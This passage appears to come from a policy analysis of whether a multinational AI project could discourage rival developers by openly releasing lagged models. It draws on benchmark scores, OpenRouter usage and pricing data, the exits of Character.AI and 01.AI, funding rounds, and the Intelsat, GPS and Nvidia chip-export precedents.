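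April 2026 is a convenient test case because a leading closed model and a leading open one came out within days of each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 on the ECI, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.60. Suppose the joint project had been level with GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier had been rising by 15 points a year (1.25 a month), and the project had openly released an older model that month.

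| Release lag | Score of the published model | Behind the frontier | Compared with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 155.60 | 3.75 | 4.00 above |
| 6 months | 151.85 | 7.50 | 0.25 above |
| 12 months | 144.35 | 15.00 | 7.25 below |

With a six-month lag, the project would have released a model about as good as one that anybody could already download. The quarter-point difference is too small to be meaningful, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. With a twelve-month lag, the project's model would have been clearly worse than the best free one and attracted few users who cared about ability.

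Actual releases show a slightly smaller gap for the longer lag. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.27, so the frontier rose by about 12 points over the following year instead of 15. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had been free since January 2026, scored 148.22, so a project releasing a model like o3 in April 2026 would have offered something slightly weaker than what was already freely available.

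The table assumes that the project is no further ahead than today's companies. If it led the best closed company by six months, its twelve-month-old model would score the same as the six-month-old model in the table and roughly tie with Kimi K2.6. The project's lead therefore determines how old its releases can be and still win users from existing open models. With a small lead, it would have to release quite recent models.

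### The falling price of a given ability

Outside developers earn the most from an ability while it is new. The price of a given level of ability can fall very quickly once a second developer reaches it, especially if that developer publishes its model's weights. In a January 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 less than two months earlier.

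Nagle and Yue give a less dramatic example from the summer of 2025. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science questions and programming problems. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Most developers charge for access by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word.

Competition among hosts explains much of the difference. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3's hosts have to cover the cost of running the model but not of training it.

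The average price that customers pay has fallen more slowly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that the price paid per token on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models from different developers, fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. This average covers whatever models customers were using at the time, and customers presumably moved to newer, more expensive models as old ones became cheap. By the time the project published a year-old model, outsiders would probably already be earning little from models of similar ability.

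### Shares of use and of spending

Most public evidence on how much people use open models comes from OpenRouter, because it handles both open and closed models. OpenRouter accounts for about 1% of world spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan's summary of Nagle and Yue's work. The table shows the open-weight share of tokens and of spending on OpenRouter and on a similar service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company.

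| Period | Service | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | about a third | not given | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Week of 13 April 2026 | OpenRouter | 48% | 15% | Borri and colleagues |
| September 2026 | OpenRouter | 72% | 27% | Capgemini, in Marchandon |
| December 2025 | Vercel | 7% | not given | Key4biz |
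| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | not given | Key4biz |

By September 2026, the open share was more than double the roughly 30% at which Aubakirova and colleagues thought it had settled in December 2025. The three rows with both figures imply that the average open-weight token cost 81% to 86% less than the average closed one throughout. Since this discount barely changed, open models' share of spending rose almost entirely because they were used more.

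These services do not represent the whole market. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since its purpose is to make switching easy. The mix of customers can also distort the figures. In the first week of 2024, when OpenRouter was still young, open models had 84% of its tokens and 48% of its spending, according to Borri and colleagues. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues note that this affects small models most, so total use of small models could be growing even as their share of OpenRouter's traffic falls.

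Interviews and surveys of companies suggest a slower shift. Kulp reported in August 2026 that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, although they were more popular in heavily regulated industries. In the Capgemini survey of 500 executives, nearly six in ten of the 259 who answered the question expected to use open-weight models more over the next year, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). These are plans, which companies may not carry out.

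Aubakirova and colleagues classified a sample of requests and found that more than half of open-model tokens in 2025 were used for roleplay, such as interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters. Programming accounted for another 15 to 20%. Open models appeal to roleplay users partly because they have fewer content filters. A joint project of governments that released only safety-tested models might struggle to attract these users, and perhaps wouldn't want to.

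### Whose income a release would threaten

Spending on open models is the income of the companies that host them, and it does not measure what closed developers lose when customers switch. The low spending shares therefore don't show that a free release would take little money from outsiders that sell frontier access. This problem does not affect the other inference from those shares, that a release would take much from outsiders whose income depends on open models.

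Suppose a company pays a closed developer $186 for 100 million tokens, at the average closed price of $1.86 per million that Nagle and Yue found. It then moves 20 million of those tokens to open models at the average open price of $0.23 per million. The closed developer's income from the company falls to $148.80, and the hosts of the open models earn $4.60. Open models then receive 3% of the company's spending, but the closed developer has lost 20% of that income. This loss is an upper limit on the usual effect, because people who use open models heavily would often have bought much less at the closed price, or nothing.

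Closed developers seem to feel some pressure. Infostart reports that OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagship models in September 2026, and interprets this as part of a price war with Chinese competitors. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned that customers might move to cheaper options, including open-weight models. The warning is weak evidence by itself, since prospectuses list many possible risks.

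It may still be correct that a release would take little business from frontier sellers, but the reason would be that existing free models are already taking it. The project would add to that loss only where its own model was better or cheaper to run. In the April 2026 example, a twelve-month lag would have added almost nothing and a six-month lag not much more. With a three-month lag, the project's model would have been four points better than any free competitor, and closed developers might have lost customers who had found Kimi K2.6 not quite good enough.

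Even then, many customers would not have switched at once. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. They couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands or reluctance to use foreign models. Borri and colleagues found that changes in open models' posted prices had no statistically significant short-run effect on use, after controlling for differences between models, dates and hosts. Open models' share has risen a lot since 2025, which suggests that some customers were only slow to switch, although the mix of customers on OpenRouter may also have changed.

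Customers may be hardest to win once another model has solved their problem. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later left sooner. They suggest that a model keeps the users for whom it first makes a task possible, because those users build their systems around it. They found no loyal early group for models such as Llama 4 Maverick, and attribute this to the models arriving when similar ones were already good enough. By the time the project published an older model, other developers would already have had the chance to win those users.

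This explanation warrants caution because two of the study's five authors are at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, and the retention evidence covers a few selected models. Borri and colleagues looked at a much larger set and found that about 5% of the accounts that tried a given model were active on it in the twelfth week, with almost no difference between open and closed models. Their measure differs from that of Aubakirova and colleagues, who counted anyone who returned during a month. Both findings fit a market in which most people try a model and leave.

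Developers of open models are more exposed, because their users can switch easily. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-model use on OpenRouter. A year later, no open model had more than about a quarter, and several newcomers had gained large shares within weeks of release. Borri and colleagues found that only 35% of the ten most used models, measured by tokens, were still in the top ten after twelve weeks, compared with 85% of the ten most used developers. Developers therefore kept their position mainly by publishing new models.

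A better free model does not always take over, though. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists choose for their research. Among papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Alibaba's Qwen, which made up half of all open-weight choices. Google's Gemma was used in 1.9% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7%. Both were free and came from well-known companies with far more money than most open developers, but this was evidently not enough for wide adoption.

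Open developers have much less revenue to lose than closed ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, customers on OpenRouter spent about $76,000 on DeepSeek's models and $2.7 million on Anthropic's. DeepSeek would have received only part of the $76,000, since other companies hosted its models too. Losing this income could seriously hurt a developer with no other business, but the project would have to publish models better than the developer's own to take it.

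The project would also have to release models often. If it releases each model three months behind the frontier and an open outsider trails the frontier by six months, the project's model is the best free one for only three months. If the project released one model a year, an outsider would offer a better free model for the other nine months. To stay ahead continuously, the project would have to release a new model every three months.

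## Do developers lose funding and staff when a strong free model appears?

An outside developer that loses customers to a free model can keep training new ones as long as investors fund it and its researchers stay. Several strong free models have come out since 2023. Each release is a natural experiment, because other developers didn't control it and their plans can be compared before and after. The comparisons are rough, since rising training costs and US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips could also have changed those plans. Companies that stop training also care how the decision looks, so they may not give their full reasons.

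### Llama and Character.AI

Meta's Llama series helped lead at least one well-known developer to stop training its own models. In 2024 Character.AI, an American start-up whose users talk to invented characters, decided to build on free models such as Llama 3.1 instead. According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, the company said that many pretrained models had become available, and that using them would let it concentrate on adapting models and developing its product. A joint project trying to crowd out developers would want them to respond this way.

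However, Character.AI gave that explanation as part of a deal with Google. Google hired the two founders and 30 of the company's researchers, out of about 130 employees, and investors received roughly two and a half times the previous share price. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* puts the deal at 2.7 billion US dollars. It also reports a different reason for the exit, that the company had largely abandoned a race against better-funded competitors. Free models let Character.AI keep its product going without its research leaders, but Google's money is probably why they left.

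The company stayed out of pretraining. A later chief executive said that it "gave up" on its founders' ambition to build AGI, and Futurism reports that it relied more than ever on open models, including DeepSeek's as well as Meta's. If either developer stopped releasing models, the company could use the other's instead of resuming pretraining.

### DeepSeek R1 and six Chinese start-ups

At the beginning of January 2025, Liu (2025) described six Chinese start-ups, each worth more than $1 billion, that had survived more than a year of intense competition: Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI. DeepSeek, which was not one of the six, published R1 later that month.

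01.AI is the clearest case of a developer that quit, and it did so in two steps. The first came in mid-December 2024, before R1's release, when it told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, Lee, the company's founder, said that only the technology giants could bear the cost of training very large models. 01.AI still planned to train smaller models of its own, but nothing bigger than its existing Yi-Lightning model.

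By March 2025, 01.AI had given up that plan too and was customising DeepSeek's models for companies in finance, gaming and law. In The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*, Lee says the change followed a surge of demand for DeepSeek from Chinese chief executives. He expected revenue of 100 million yuan (about $13 million) in the first quarter, as much as in the whole of 2024. This fits Gallini's argument about licensing, since 01.AI expected to gain more by building on the free model than by competing with it. Lee had a reason to praise DeepSeek's models, since he was selling services based on them.

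Baichuan's case is less clear. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) links the company's move into medicine to DeepSeek's emergence. But Baichuan had already trained a medical model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, and that work must have begun before DeepSeek released R1. According to Baichuan's description, its second medical model builds on Qwen2.5-32B, a free model from Alibaba. Baichuan did replace its own pretraining with another company's for that product, but the free model wasn't DeepSeek's, and the description gives no reason for the change.

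At least three of the other four developers kept training models. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI start-ups overhaul business models after DeepSeek’s success*, which summarises Financial Times reporting from March 2025, says Moonshot cut its chatbot's marketing budget to focus on training. In that case a strong free competitor led a developer to shift money towards research, the opposite of what a joint project would want.

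| Developer | What it did | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Stopped its largest training runs | December 2024, before R1 | Only technology giants can afford them |
| 01.AI | Replaced its own models with DeepSeek's | By March 2025 | Customer demand; pretraining needs hundreds of millions of users |
| Baichuan | Narrowed its business to medicine | March–April 2025 | To concentrate resources on its core business |
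| Moonshot | Moved money from marketing to training | By March 2025 | None given publicly |
| Zhipu | Built up sales to companies and planned a stock market listing | By March 2025 | None given publicly |
| MiniMax | Founder said he should have published models from the start | Early 2025 | Not applicable |

The MiniMax founder's remark comes from The Korea Times (2025). Lee expected many more exits. He predicted that Chinese model development would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and TechNode (2025) reports that he thought investors in both countries were moving their money from foundation models to applications. But sixteen months later, Moonshot, which was not one of the three companies he named, released arguably the strongest open-weight model in the world.

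Some publicly funded projects have also switched to foreign base models. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, then built later versions on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Projects like this were never close to the frontier, so their switching adds little to any frontier developer's lead.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of two gpt-oss models in August 2025 resembles the crowding-out strategy more closely than R1's release does, because a frontier developer was publishing models weaker than its best. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes the release as a response to open-weight competition. It cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that OpenAI used only publicly known components in the models' architecture so that it could release something useful without revealing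 the methods behind its paid models. A joint project would want to do the same.

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), by contrast, presents the models as a way to encourage undecided countries to build on American AI. The company was competing for users, and it did not say that it wanted other developers to stop training.

No developer is widely known to have given up pretraining because of gpt-oss. Chinese developers kept publishing stronger models, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, entered the market eleven months later. This is weak evidence against the strategy, since we can learn little about the effect of a regular series from a single release. But it suggests that a famous, well-funded developer cannot drive out its competitors just by publishing a respectable model.

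### The Chinese releases of 2026

Share prices show investors' reactions sooner than company decisions do. Z.AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, Z.AI's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's 16%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. Z.AI fell another 19.6% on the next trading day. Zhang (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, argues that investors doubted Z.AI's rapid sales growth would last because customers could now try, for free, a stronger model with the same uses.

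The timing of Z.AI's fundraising shows how much such a fall can matter. By the end of June, the company had spent more than 93% of the HK$4.9 billion it raised in January. On 13 July, four days before K3, it completed a sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). After the two falls, the shares traded at about HK$890. Selling the same number of shares at that price would have raised about HK$17.6 billion, or 44% less.

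A strong rival release can therefore make raising money much more expensive without making it impossible. Z.AI could also have sold more shares at the lower price. It already had enough cash to last, by its own estimate, until the end of 2027, so K3 gave it no immediate reason to stop training. To affect an outsider's next model, a joint project would have to release its own model before a funding round, not just after one.

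The share prices exaggerate the effect of a free model. Only about 13.5% of Z.AI's shares trade freely (Stephan, 2026, *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock*), so single pieces of news move the price a lot. The price had jumped 33% in one day in June after a bank raised its price target, and had fallen more than 17% in early July when chip shares dropped. Technology shares across Asia were also falling on the day of the K3 launch. K3's weights were not yet available that day, and Moonshot charged roughly as much for hosted access as Anthropic did for its mid-priced Sonnet models, so investors may have been reacting to a better competitor as much as to a free one.

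Cheap models had a similar but smaller effect. Z.AI and MiniMax each lost more than 8% when DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek's low-cost model deals fresh blow to rivals OpenAI, Z.AI*. The research firm Artificial Analysis describes a "death zone" around DeepSeek, where a competitor must either charge less or be clearly more capable. A joint project's release would put competitors in a similar position, but only while its model remained good value.

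The decline continued, and by November Z.AI's shares were more than 85% below their June peak, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026), and MiniMax's had fallen below their issue price. By then global stock markets were falling and Chinese regulators had reportedly told banks informally to pause new listings. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* also mentions price cuts by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the prospect that investors would sell Z.AI and MiniMax shares to buy DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. A Bank of America analyst expected China's ten or more AI laboratories to drop in number, but could not say which would go first.

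### Money for new and existing open developers

Over the same period, investors put very large sums into developers that give their models away. Moonshot had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion, but it closed the round at $3.5 billion soon after K3's launch, at a valuation of $35 billion (*China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Investors knew that the company planned to publish K3's weights, which it did on 27 July.

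| Developer | Recent open model | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | $3.5 billion in July 2026; a later private round at a valuation of about $50 billion |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | $7.4 billion reported in July 2026; at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion) reported in October, possibly in the same round |
| Z.AI | GLM series | HK$4.9 billion in January 2026 and HK$31.4 billion in July |
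| Thinking Machines | Inkling, July 2026 | About $2 billion in July 2025, before it had released a model |
| IFM, Abu Dhabi | K2 Horizon, September 2026 | No public figure; part of a national AI programme |

Most of the Chinese private-funding figures come from unnamed people familiar with the deals. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a measure of what current customers would pay over a year, was also growing quickly. It rose from $300 million in June to about $1 billion by early October, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Bloomberg also warned that a Chinese data-security investigation could affect the possible listing.

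The developers in the table have different reasons to continue. Moonshot and Z.AI need investors to believe in future sales. IFM released six models on 3 September with their training data, code and methods, and Marchandon describes the launch as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a centre for AI. Xiaomi makes phones and cars and can pay for models out of that business. Mint ranks its MiMo models slightly ahead of the latest ones from Z.AI and MiniMax. A joint project's free model would reduce the income of developers like Z.AI but have little effect on Xiaomi's.

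These cases may understate how much a joint project could hurt other developers' funding. R1 and K3 gave customers a free alternative to other developers' models, but they also showed that a fairly small company could get close to the frontier, which made similar companies look like better investments. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, who thinks the success of Chinese models demonstrates the value of publishing weights. A release by a project funded by several governments would also give customers a free alternative, but it wouldn't encourage investors in the same way. They might even conclude that nobody without a government's budget could compete.

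### Free models, training costs and chips

Training costs alone could explain 01.AI's first step. Its 2024 revenue was about $14 million, so a training run costing, for illustration, $50 million would have taken more than three and a half years of total revenue to repay. DeepSeek removed 01.AI's reason to keep training the smaller models it could still afford. Lee blamed both, saying in Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) that the presence of rich technology companies and fast-improving open models made investing in proprietary models "courageous".

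Moonshot, by contrast, has annual revenue of $1 billion. At that rate it would take in $200 million, the cost of the run in the earlier base example, in less than two and a half months, before subtracting the cost of serving customers. The $3.5 billion it raised in July would pay for 17 such runs.

There would be far fewer runs if costs rise as Nathan Lambert expects. He writes in Interconnects that training relevant models is starting to cost billions of dollars, and he predicts that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu will all show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they keep their current strategy. He expects most companies to publish small, adaptable models and keep their best ones closed. If he is right, many open-weight outsiders would leave the frontier even if a joint project published nothing. It would then be easy to wrongly blame the project's releases for those exits. The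 releases might still hasten some exits, since high training costs make a given loss of revenue harder to survive.

Chip shortages make large training runs harder, but Lee argued in The Edge Malaysia's *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout* that American restrictions had pushed Chinese developers to innovate. Lee also argued that DeepSeek trained and ran its models for a fifth to a tenth of what OpenAI and others spent. Lower costs would make such a developer harder to deter.

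A shortage of computing power can also make a developer more likely to publish its weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it had too little to serve them. Chan says that publishing weights lets Chinese developers use computing capacity other people have paid for. Publishing may also bring in money, since Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in September, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Export controls might therefore weaken outsiders' training while increasing the share of them that publish, so a joint project shouldn't assume that controls and free releases serve the same goal.

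### Where researchers go

In both of the clearest exits, researchers moved to a stronger developer. Character.AI's researchers joined Google to work on its Gemini models. Alibaba's Tongyi division, which makes the Qwen models, made offers to 01.AI's pretraining team, and Lee said that employees who still dreamed of building AGI were welcome to join the two companies' joint laboratory. Interconnects cites high-profile departures from Qwen and from Ai2, an American non-profit laboratory, as further signs of how hard it is to keep pace.

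Such moves could help the outsider closest to the frontier. In the earlier example of three outsiders trailing by 6, 9 and 15 months, suppose a free model causes the weakest to close. If its best researchers join the strongest and cut that company's lag to five months, the release has shortened the project's lead by a month. The gain from new staff may well be smaller, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But people who want to work at the frontier are unlikely to leave the field because their own employer has stopped.

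Research on public R&D (research and development) spending suggests what might happen if the project competed for these researchers directly. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US federal R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists cannot grow quickly, so part of any new public money pays the same people more. Private firms that receive no public money have to pay more too, so they do less research.

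In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen reached a more encouraging conclusion for private research. They estimated the effect of public funding across industries in rich countries and among French firms, using changes in defence research budgets, which governments often make for military reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. A 10% increase in publicly funded R&D led to roughly a 5% increase in privately funded R&D. Researchers' employment and pay both rose, and private research in the same industry also increased in other countries.

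These results are compatible. Public spending can raise researchers' pay and still increase total research if it creates knowledge that firms can use or attracts more people into the field. However, much of the public money that Moretti and colleagues studied went to private firms, whereas a joint project might do most of its work itself. Few people have run very large training runs, and it takes years for others to gain that experience. So a joint project would probably draw researchers away from outsiders at first, as Goolsbee's results imply. After several years, former employees and published findings could help outsiders instead.

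### Hiring as a separate lever

The project can decide whether to hire researchers separately from whether to release models. Hiring raises outside developers' costs however they are funded, so unlike a free model, it puts pressure even on those that don't depend on revenue from their models. It also doesn't put any capabilities on the internet.

The project's hiring would also let it release models later. If competition for staff added $50 million to the cost of each model in the base example, the break-even lag would rise from 12 months to 14. The project could then hold its models back for two more months with the same deterrent effect.

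Hiring away staff could be very expensive. Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI, or about $84 million for each of the 32 people who moved, although part of the money was for a licence to the company's technology. Nationality and security rules would also limit whom the project could recruit. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and worked at Meta and Google before he started the company. A joint project could try to recruit people like him earlier in their careers, if its member governments agreed to give them visas and access to its work.

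## Would governments that want their own AI stop funding it?

A government can fund a developer to keep training models after the developer's customers and investors have left. Whether it would still do so once a joint project released a free model depends on what it wants from having its own.

### Reasons to pay when a free model exists

One reason governments want their own AI is fear of losing access to foreign systems. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that foreign owners can restrict or withdraw access at any time. It describes a "dependency dilemma", in which countries that rely on foreign AI expose themselves to pressure and countries that avoid it fall behind. Published weights remove part of this fear, since nobody can switch off a copy on a country's own computers. But they don't guarantee access to the next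 model, and a copy downloaded in 2026 may be of little use by 2028.

Armed forces have further reasons to want their own AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) predicts that AGI will help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drone control and military research. A government may not want to depend on a model that a possible adversary helped to design for this work. The project would presumably also train its releases to refuse to help with weapons. An army could remove the refusals, but its model would still be older than the ones the project's members had.

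Language and law are weaker reasons to train a model from scratch, because a country can adapt free weights to its own language and run them on its own computers, which keeps its data under its own law. Ukraine is doing this with Google's Gemma. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".

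Some governments want a domestic AI industry as much as they want a model to use. A free foreign model would help domestic companies that use AI but could ruin the ones that build it. A government may also fund open models to gain influence abroad. The Tony Blair Institute argues that the US and China both expect exported models to draw other countries towards their chips, cloud services and technical standards. A free model from a joint project would compete for the same influence, so a government with this aim might spend more in response.

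### When the subsidy covers the whole cost

The earlier break-even condition was *r*(*L* − *m*) + *S* ≥ *C*. If a government pays the whole training cost, the subsidy *S* equals *C* and the condition becomes

*r*(*L* − *m*) ≥ 0.

The outsider's window for selling its model, *L* − *m*, can fall to zero but no lower, so the condition always holds. The outsider would still cover its costs even if the project published its model on the day it finished training.

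The table applies this to the earlier base example, where training costs $200 million.

| Subsidy | Break-even lag |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| $100 million | 8 months |
| $150 million | 6 months |
| $190 million | 4.4 months |
| $200 million | None; no release date deters the outsider |

A government that had already promised an outside developer $190 million would probably provide the last $10 million, although in theory the project could still deter the developer by publishing before the developer launched its model.

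A private company might still give up even if a subsidy covered its whole cost, because it could earn more by building on the free model. If that alternative were worth $50 million, a company with a $200 million subsidy would still have a break-even lag of six months. The government would have to either pay $250 million, which would make the company indifferent to the release date, or run the laboratory itself.

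A free model could also change how much a government is willing to pay for its own. Suppose a domestic model costs $200 million, and without a free alternative the government would value it at $300 million, made up of $200 million for its usefulness to the economy and $100 million for independence from foreign suppliers. An equally good free model would provide the economic benefit anyway, so the government would be spending $200 million to get $100 million worth of independence, and it should stop. If it valued independence at $250 million, it should continue. An older free model would provide only part of the economic benefit, so it would be less likely to change the decision.

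The strategy could therefore work on some governments but not others. Nobody can directly observe how much a government values independence, but past decisions about other technologies give some indication.

### Intelsat kept its partners for about a decade

The satellite organisation Intelsat, MacAskill's model for an AI project, began in 1964 with a rule against separate regional systems. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated for the best terms they could get. According to Forethought, Intelsat then held a near-monopoly in international communications satellites for over a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and stayed small.

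Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for what they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technical data and inventions, and contracts for their companies if the bids were competitive. These terms gave members less reason to build a rival, but some still wanted to. Armed forces also set up their own classified satellite systems.

The US had won its favourable terms in Intelsat in 1964 partly by promising to renegotiate them. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40%. They also included a procedure for setting up separate systems, though the US had wanted to keep the ban on them. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s.

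A similar delay would be a great success for a joint AI project. But Intelsat achieved its decade-long delay largely through a ban that its members had accepted because they could not yet build an alternative. Today's strongest outside AI developers trail the frontier by months, and a project that did not include China could not bind Chinese developers with a membership rule.

### GPS was free, and Europe built Galileo

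The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a closer match for the strategy, because the US government has offered it free to civilians since 1983 but kept the best version for itself until 2000. *Selective Availability*, a US government web page, describes how the military made the public signal less accurate for national security reasons. The US stopped doing this in May 2000, and President Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilians would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more accurately.

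The US government's *GPS SA Factsheet* attributes the dominance of GPS to its free signal and to the free publication of the specifications that companies need to make receivers. But free access did not stop other governments from building their own systems, such as the European Union's Galileo and China's BeiDou.

The European Commission had set out its reasons in *Galileo* while the signal was still degraded. It complained that existing systems did not fully meet civilian needs, and that Europe had no control over systems on which its safety would depend. It also worried that the owners might later change the service or charge too much for it. A more accurate signal dealt with part of the first complaint but did not give Europe any control.

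The United States and Europe still disagreed about Galileo after the improvement. In March 2002, the US State Department wrote in *U.S. Global Positioning System and European Galileo System* (2002) that there was "no compelling need" for Galileo. Days later, the European Commission's transport department said that Europe should not remain dependent on an American monopoly, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). The European Space Agency, which helped to build Galileo, later wrote in *Why Europe needs Galileo* that independence was the chief reason for it.

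American policy gave the Commission some grounds for concern. CORDIS's *No need for Galileo says USA* reports that the State Department would oppose anything that reduced its ability to deny signals to enemies in a crisis. According to the 2000 fact sheet, the military could by then degrade the signal in one region at a time. In 2007 the US decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the old feature for degrading the signal worldwide. This made the 2000 decision permanent but did not require the US to give up regional denial.

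GPS is more like hosted access than published weights, because its owner keeps control of the signal. A government that downloads a model would be safer in this respect.

The free GPS signal may at least have slowed Europe down. ESA dates the EU's interest in its own system to the early 1990s, and Galileo was still preparing for its first tests in orbit more than a decade later. Large European projects are often slow for other reasons, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was due to GPS. Even a long delay would have a different value in AI, where a rival only a few months behind already matters.

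### Selling China the fourth-best chip

The US has recently tried something similar with AI chips. Export controls have limited China's access to advanced Nvidia chips since 2022, but the US has at times let Nvidia sell weaker or older ones there. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). He described the product on offer as America's fourth best.

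A month later, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a more precise rule. The US would sell China only chips marginally better than the best China could make at commercial scale, and would limit China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The committee expected this to prolong China's dependence. A joint project would follow the same logic if it published models just good enough to beat the best free alternative.

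Chinese regulators resisted almost immediately. At the end of July they summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to access or track it (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Three agencies also discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because they found Lutnick's remarks insulting, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

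In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January 2026, including independent testing, a 25% tariff on eligible chips and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the quantity sold to US customers. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

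Those companies wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Yet about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

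China's restrictions on foreign chips were selective. AsiaOne cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for running the models. Beijing was therefore using foreign technology to strengthen its AI developers while reserving some of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

A government could treat a free model the same way, letting its laboratories study and adapt the project's releases while requiring ministries, banks and state companies to buy domestic models. Outside developers would then keep much of their income and also benefit from the releases.

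American policy also makes recent sales hard to interpret. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Trump administration had moved to tighten its export rules the day before, so Beijing's import limits may not explain the halt.

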